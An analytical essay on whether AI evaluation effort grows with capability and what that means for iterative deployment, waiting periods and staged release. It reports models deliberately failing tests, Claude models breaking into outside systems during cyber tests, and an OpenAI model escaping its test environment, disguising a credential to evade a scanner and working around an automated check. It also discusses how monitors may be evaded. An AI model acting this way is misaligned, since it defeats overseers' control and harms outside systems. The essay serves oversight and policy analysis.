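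Test awareness matters much less for demonstrating an ability than for ruling one out. When Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to publish an iPhone app, they told it that it was being evaluated, since a model that completes the task has shown that it can, whatever it believed. A failure is harder to interpret, because a model that recognises the test might fail on purpose. Testers who want an upper bound on a model's ability therefore have to look for signs of deliberate failure, for example by reading the model's reasoning. In tests of how a model tends to behave, test awareness can cast doubt on even good results.

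One carefully checked success is enough to show that a model can do something. Cheating is a problem here too, because a false success looks like a real one until someone reads the record. Kapoor and colleagues note that records of long tasks can run to hundreds of millions of tokens. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 5,000 hours to read 100 million tokens, so testers have to rely on software to find the parts worth reading, and it may miss some of them.

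Testers also have to stop models from reaching real systems. The break-in at Hugging Face was one such case, and Anthropic disclosed four others between July and September. In those, Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, after a misconfiguration connected the tests to the internet. Preventing this takes better isolation, closer monitoring and more checks before a run starts, none of which chip engineers need when they simulate a design.

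### Are these costs paid only once?

One reply is that most of this work has to be done only once. A tester can build a secure environment, write software to detect cheating, and use both for every later model. Kapoor and colleagues spent only about eight hours and $50 setting up their iPhone trial. The US Department of Energy has a shared testbed called Stormbreaker, in which testers can keep making a scenario harder until the model fails. That should let them use one environment for several generations of models.

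If a set-up costs $F$ to build and serves $m$ models, and testing each model on it costs another $v$, the cost per model is

$$\frac{F}{m} + v$$

Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure. If that occupied five people at $350,000 a year each, $F$ would be about $730,000, while $v$ was about $2,000 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The construction cost per model would be about $243,000 if spread over the three models tested so far, but about $24,000 if spread over 30. Almost all the money goes on construction, so the cost per model depends mainly on how long the network remains useful.

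How long a test stays useful depends on what testers want to show. AISI can go on using Zero Energy for years to identify models that have this level of ability, and it plans to test models from other companies. But it can no longer use the network to set an upper bound on the ability of the best models, because both Astra models beat it every time they finished a run. Henry de Zoete, who runs the institute, had expected it to last a lot longer. To set an upper bound, AISI needs a harder network, and if that one also takes five months to build, the time horizon will grow about 2.6-fold in the meantime.

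Having to keep building new networks doesn't by itself mean that effort grows with capability. If AISI needed one new network a year and each took as much work as the last, its annual effort would stay the same. That effort would rise if harder networks took more work to build or became obsolete sooner. Zero Energy's build time alone can't show which will happen.

The argument that isolation takes a fixed amount of effort is more convincing for some kinds of isolation than for others. A standard check before each test could catch an accidental internet connection, however capable the model is. But if a model actively looks for a way out, the containment has to be stronger than the model's hacking ability. Chan told Axios that it is hard to build a secure box for something "much smarter than you". GPT-6.2 Astra has already broken into a network that security professionals designed to be difficult,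 so testers may need to rebuild environments that were secure enough for earlier models before they can safely use them for the next ones.

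## What does each answer imply for iterative deployment?

Iterative deployment means releasing successive models and using what developers learn from each one to make the next safer. It depends on developers understanding each model in time to improve the next. If an adequate evaluation takes the same time for every model, developers can keep learning this way as long as new models don't arrive too quickly. If evaluations take longer as models improve, testers will fall behind, possibly within months, unless developers slow down or change how they release models.

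### The case for learning from each release

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* makes the best-known case for iterative deployment. The company once expected advanced AI to arrive in a sudden jump, so it treated early models with great caution and at first held back GPT-2 over fears of misuse. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, so it argues that the way to make the next system safe "is to learn from the current system" and that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

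OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes staff's limited, monitored use of a new model that could work on one problem for very long periods. In one case the model got past the barriers around its test environment and posted its results on a public website. In another it disguised a login credential so that a security scanner would miss it. OpenAI's existing evaluations hadn't caught this behaviour.

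OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions during long runs and added a monitor that reviews a whole run instead of single actions. Then it restored limited access. It concluded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior", so developers also need to watch models in use.

This is good evidence that use reveals faults that tests miss. But iterative deployment worked because OpenAI understood the faults before it expanded access or moved on to another model. The lessons also have to apply to later models, and OpenAI concedes that insights from earlier ones are "useful but not definitive".

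### When do testers fall behind?

Suppose a new model arrives every $G$ weeks and an adequate evaluation takes $E$ weeks. If $E$ is smaller than $G$, the developer has $G - E$ weeks to use the findings before the next model arrives.

Anthropic's Mythos models appeared in April, June, September and November 2026, about ten weeks apart on average, so 10 is a realistic value for $G$. The examples below assume that $E$ starts at 6, which is longer than METR's standard evaluation and shorter than its 11-week assessment of Anthropic.

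If neither number changes, the developer has four weeks to use the findings on every model.

Faster releases can use up those four weeks even if evaluation gets no harder. METR found that capability at Anthropic had been improving about twice as fast as before, and *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that the acceleration could compound as better models speed up research. At twice the pace, a developer that released a model after each fixed amount of progress would cut the gap between releases from ten weeks to five, and a six-week evaluation would finish a week after the next model arrived. The developer could keep the ten-week gap, but each model would then be a bigger step up from the last.

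Testers also fall behind if evaluation takes longer as capability grows. With the time horizon doubling every 3.6 months, each model's horizon is about 56% longer than that of the model released ten weeks earlier. If evaluation time grows with the square root of the horizon, each evaluation takes about 25% longer than the last.

The table shows how many weeks the developer has to use the findings on each model. A negative number means the next model arrives before the findings do.

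| Model | $E$ and $G$ fixed | $E$ fixed, $G$ shrinks by a week each time | $E$ grows with capability, $G$ fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |
| 2nd | 4 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 3rd | 4 | 2 | 0.7 |
| 4th | 4 | 1 | −1.7 |
| 5th | 4 | 0 | −4.6 |
| 6th | 4 | −1 | −8.2 |

With a fixed gap between models, the number of months until evaluation takes longer than that gap is

$$t = \frac{3.6}{a} \log_2 \frac{G}{E}$$

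where $a$ is the scaling exponent for calendar time. Starting from ten weeks and six, $t$ is about 13 months if $a$ is 0.2, five months if it is 0.5, and less than three if it is 1. Halving the time an evaluation takes adds $3.6/a$ months, or about seven months if $a$ is 0.5.

Society may fall behind too. OpenAI wants gradual releases to give people time to adapt, and that time also depends on the gap between models. Amodei argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions already move far more slowly than AI.

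### What parallel testing can fix

Suppose evaluation times grow as in the last column and one team tests the models in order. The team is still testing the fourth model when the fifth arrives, and it finishes testing the sixth about 24 weeks after its arrival. A second team would remove the queue and cut the delay to about 18 weeks. But the seventh model would have arrived eight weeks before the sixth's evaluation ended, so its developer would have built it without those findings.

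Testers can also divide a single evaluation between more people and computers. If they can share out 12 of the 18 weeks of work, four times the staff and computing would cut those 12 weeks to three. The other six weeks are work that can't be split, such as one very long run, so the whole evaluation would take about nine weeks, just inside the ten-week gap. If the part that can't be split grows beyond ten weeks, the evaluation won't fit in the gap however many testers are added.

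The effect of slower evaluation depends on whether the developer releases a model by default when its evaluation is unfinished. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, criticised the company's statement on this point, arguing that it subtly favoured release unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). Under such a rule, if evaluation slowed, the public would get models that testers understood less well instead of getting them later.

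### Spending more or releasing less often

One response is to give safety work a larger share of the developer's resources. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies disclose how they use their computing power and move much of it away from improving capabilities. In its example, research that doesn't improve capabilities, such as safety research, rises from 4% of computing power to 11%.

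If evaluation's budget rose by the same factor of 2.75 and the need for it grew in proportion to the time horizon, the increase would cover about five months of growth. A company can't keep multiplying evaluation's share of its resources, but each increase also slows work on the next model, which lengthens $G$. Anthropic's recent staff moves should similarly add evaluation capacity and slow work on the next model. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that more than 100 people are moving to alignment, security and safeguards work, including several of the company's most senior capabilities leads.

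A developer can also lengthen $G$ directly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) called for slower progress "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". Anthropic's six-week delay, described earlier, lengthens $G$ by postponing pretraining, the first main stage of building a model. The company has separately paused general releases until its misuse classifiers improve.

A company that slows down alone risks losing its lead. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei as saying leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". The delay may also achieve little if research continues in the meantime. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the delay will push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, but thinks this estimate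 is slightly too low.

### The proposed waiting period

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called for a law requiring every frontier developer to have risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the company. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A government agency could extend the wait substantially.

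The wait restricts only how developers use a model in research, so they could still sell it. It would give testers time to find faults before the model helped build its successor. An evaluation as long as METR's 11-week assessment would fit into a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which is barely long enough for METR's standard evaluation. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters story, attributes the difference to investors' pressure to keep releasing models. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and says Anthropic may extend it.

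Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a much longer slowdown. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks respectively. These are medians of very uncertain forecasts. The estimate for the longer wait assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement, whereas Amodei's wording covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer might avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps.

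A fixed wait would also become too short if evaluation time kept growing. If evaluations started at six weeks and the exponent were 0.5, they would take longer than 60 days after about four months and longer than 90 days after about eight. The wait itself would slow progress somewhat, so evaluations would reach those lengths later. Still, the agency's power to lengthen the wait may matter more than its initial length.

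### Testing less, or testing earlier

Testers could save time by checking only what has changed since the last model. This works reasonably well when the change is outside the model. For example, after OpenAI built its new monitor, it replayed a small set of situations where its long-running model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed low in severity. The replays weren't exact, because the model didn't always try the same thing again.

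Changes are much harder to isolate in a newly trained model than in a new chip. Unlike a chip, a neural network has no separate blocks that testers can check once and reuse, and further training can alter behaviour that seems unrelated to the training's purpose. Repeating old tests will show whether known faults have returned, but testers also need to look for new ones.

Starting evaluation during training is more promising. If testers can do four weeks of a ten-week evaluation on unfinished versions, six weeks remain when the model is ready, plus the time to repeat some tests on the final version, whose abilities and behaviour may differ. Early testing could also catch a dangerous model before staff start using it widely, which testing just before release can't do.

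### Restricting early access

Developers can release a model to a few users first. In April, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of a leap in its hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software. On 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

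Restricting access reduces the evaluation needed for the first stage. In the earlier example, where each failure caused $10,000 of harm, 10 million uses a year required 300,000 clean trials. With 100,000 uses a year, the same limit on total harm would require only 3,000. Trusted users are also less likely to attempt attacks, and defenders can start preparing before wider release.

The two months between these launches weren't long enough to settle what Mythos Preview could do. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them. By then, Anthropic was already releasing Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. It could do so because it relied on Fable 5's safeguards, so the decision depended less on the model's exact ability than on how well those safeguards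 worked.

Staged release makes iterative deployment less effective at finding faults, because fewer people use the model. A failure that happens once in 100,000 uses would appear about 100 times a week in a model with 10 million weekly uses, but about once in ten weeks in a model with 10,000. The head start is also temporary, because of the falling prices that Cottier described.

### Relying on monitoring after release

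Monitoring can find faults that testers did not anticipate, and it covers the tasks people use a model for. OpenAI's monitor can also pause a suspicious session and prompt the user to check it, which may stop harm in progress. OpenAI reported no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access.

But several weeks of limited use can't rule out rare failures, and monitors have to improve as models do. The long-running model had already worked around one automated check by taking steps that each looked acceptable. A more capable model might also get around a monitor that reviews whole runs. Developers would then have to test their monitors against each new model, which would use up some of the evaluation effort saved by relying on monitoring.

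### Objections to waiting for evaluations

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argues that the rules impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*) and don't work at all for the many small custom models that businesses use.

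The arithmetic supports part of Sacks's objection. A $10 million evaluation adds 1% to the cost of a billion-dollar training run but doubles the cost of a $10 million one. The objection is strongest if the scaling exponent is 0, because a small model would then need as much evaluation as a frontier model. With an exponent of 0.5, a model a hundredth as capable would need a tenth of the effort, or $1 million.

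Amodei's proposals are for frontier models, so most small custom models should fall outside them. VandeHei and Allen reply to Sacks that safety advocates also worry about small models that people can download and modify. That worry is a reason for the rules to cover such models, but covering them would make the cost problem worse.

The motives of the people proposing the rules are a separate concern. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is winning that competition and questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all. These doubts about motive are a good reason to let a government agency set the waiting period, but they don't show that the period should be shorter.

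Others object that waiting for evaluations offers too little protection. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, criticises plans that let a company proceed once it has convinced auditors that a model is safe. Nobody yet knows how to argue this convincingly for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so commercial pressure could lead auditors to accept weak arguments. Companies might also avoid tests that could produce alarming results. Westover would rather start with simpler limits, such as barring developers from using any model less than six months old for AI research.

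Regulators can apply such limits without an adequate evaluation, but the limits would delay harmless models as much as dangerous ones. OpenAI's latest proposal, in *People must remain in control of the future*, is closer to what Westover criticises. It calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to VandeHei and Allen, developers would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold.

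In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) writes that many people now support "pacing" AI but haven't agreed on what it means or how to enforce it. Leicht expects governments to attempt it anyway, and fears that they will choose a flawed version if nobody has worked out a better one.

### Which faults can a developer undo?

The chip industry can tolerate a low rate of first-silicon success because most faults appear in prototypes, before volume production. The closest match in AI to a faulty prototype is OpenAI's long-running model, whose faults appeared in limited internal use. Updating a model that runs on the developer's own computers can be easier than respinning a chip, because it requires no manufacturing.

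But a faulty prototype chip normally does no harm outside the laboratory, whereas an AI agent can affect outside systems before its developer has released it. When OpenAI's model posted its results publicly, the company quickly took the post down but couldn't reverse the leak, which was fairly harmless. Other people had already seen the post, and six later record-setting entries in the same public contest cited the model's method.

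| Fault | What the developer can do | What it can't undo |
|---|---|---|
| Bad answers or weak safeguards in a model on its own computers | Replace the model or add a filter | Harm that users have already caused or suffered |
| Dangerous abilities in a model whose weights it has released | Warn people and stop distributing the weights | Copies that others can run and modify |
| Harmful actions during training or internal use | Pause the model and strengthen containment | Damage to outside systems |
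| An attack that someone carried out with the model | Close the attacker's account | Stolen data or physical harm |

Weights are the numbers set during a model's training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Once a developer releases the weights, or someone steals them, the developer can no longer withdraw the model. OpenAI says that before developers share a model's weights, they should therefore consider how a malicious user could modify it.

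Marius Hobbhahn, quoted by Axios, no longer sees release as the important barrier because a model can cause harm earlier, during training or internal use. The equivalent in chip development would be a prototype that is dangerous before the chip ships.

Hobbhahn's argument is about models that misbehave on their own. Release still matters a great deal for misuse, because criminals can't use a model they have no access to. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview for this reason. Developers therefore need some evaluation before they use a model widely inside the company, and more before they release it to the public.

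### If effort can stay fixed

If an adequate evaluation always took six weeks, iterative deployment would be much easier to sustain. Developers could plan for the delay, and testers would need more staff only if the number of models grew. A fixed waiting period could stay long enough for years. Companies would also find it harder to argue that they couldn't afford thorough testing.

That wouldn't by itself make iterative deployment safe. Models could still arrive less than six weeks apart, and a developer under commercial pressure could release a model before the findings were ready, or ignore them. The evaluation might be adequate for deciding on a release but come too late to prevent harm during training or internal use.

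Developers can learn from mistakes after release only if people can recover from those mistakes. A developer can release a chatbot that gives bad legal advice, study the complaints and improve the next version. It can't do the same with a model that helps someone start an epidemic. Testers have to finish checking for faults of that kind before anyone outside a secure setting uses the model, even if the evaluation takes only six weeks.
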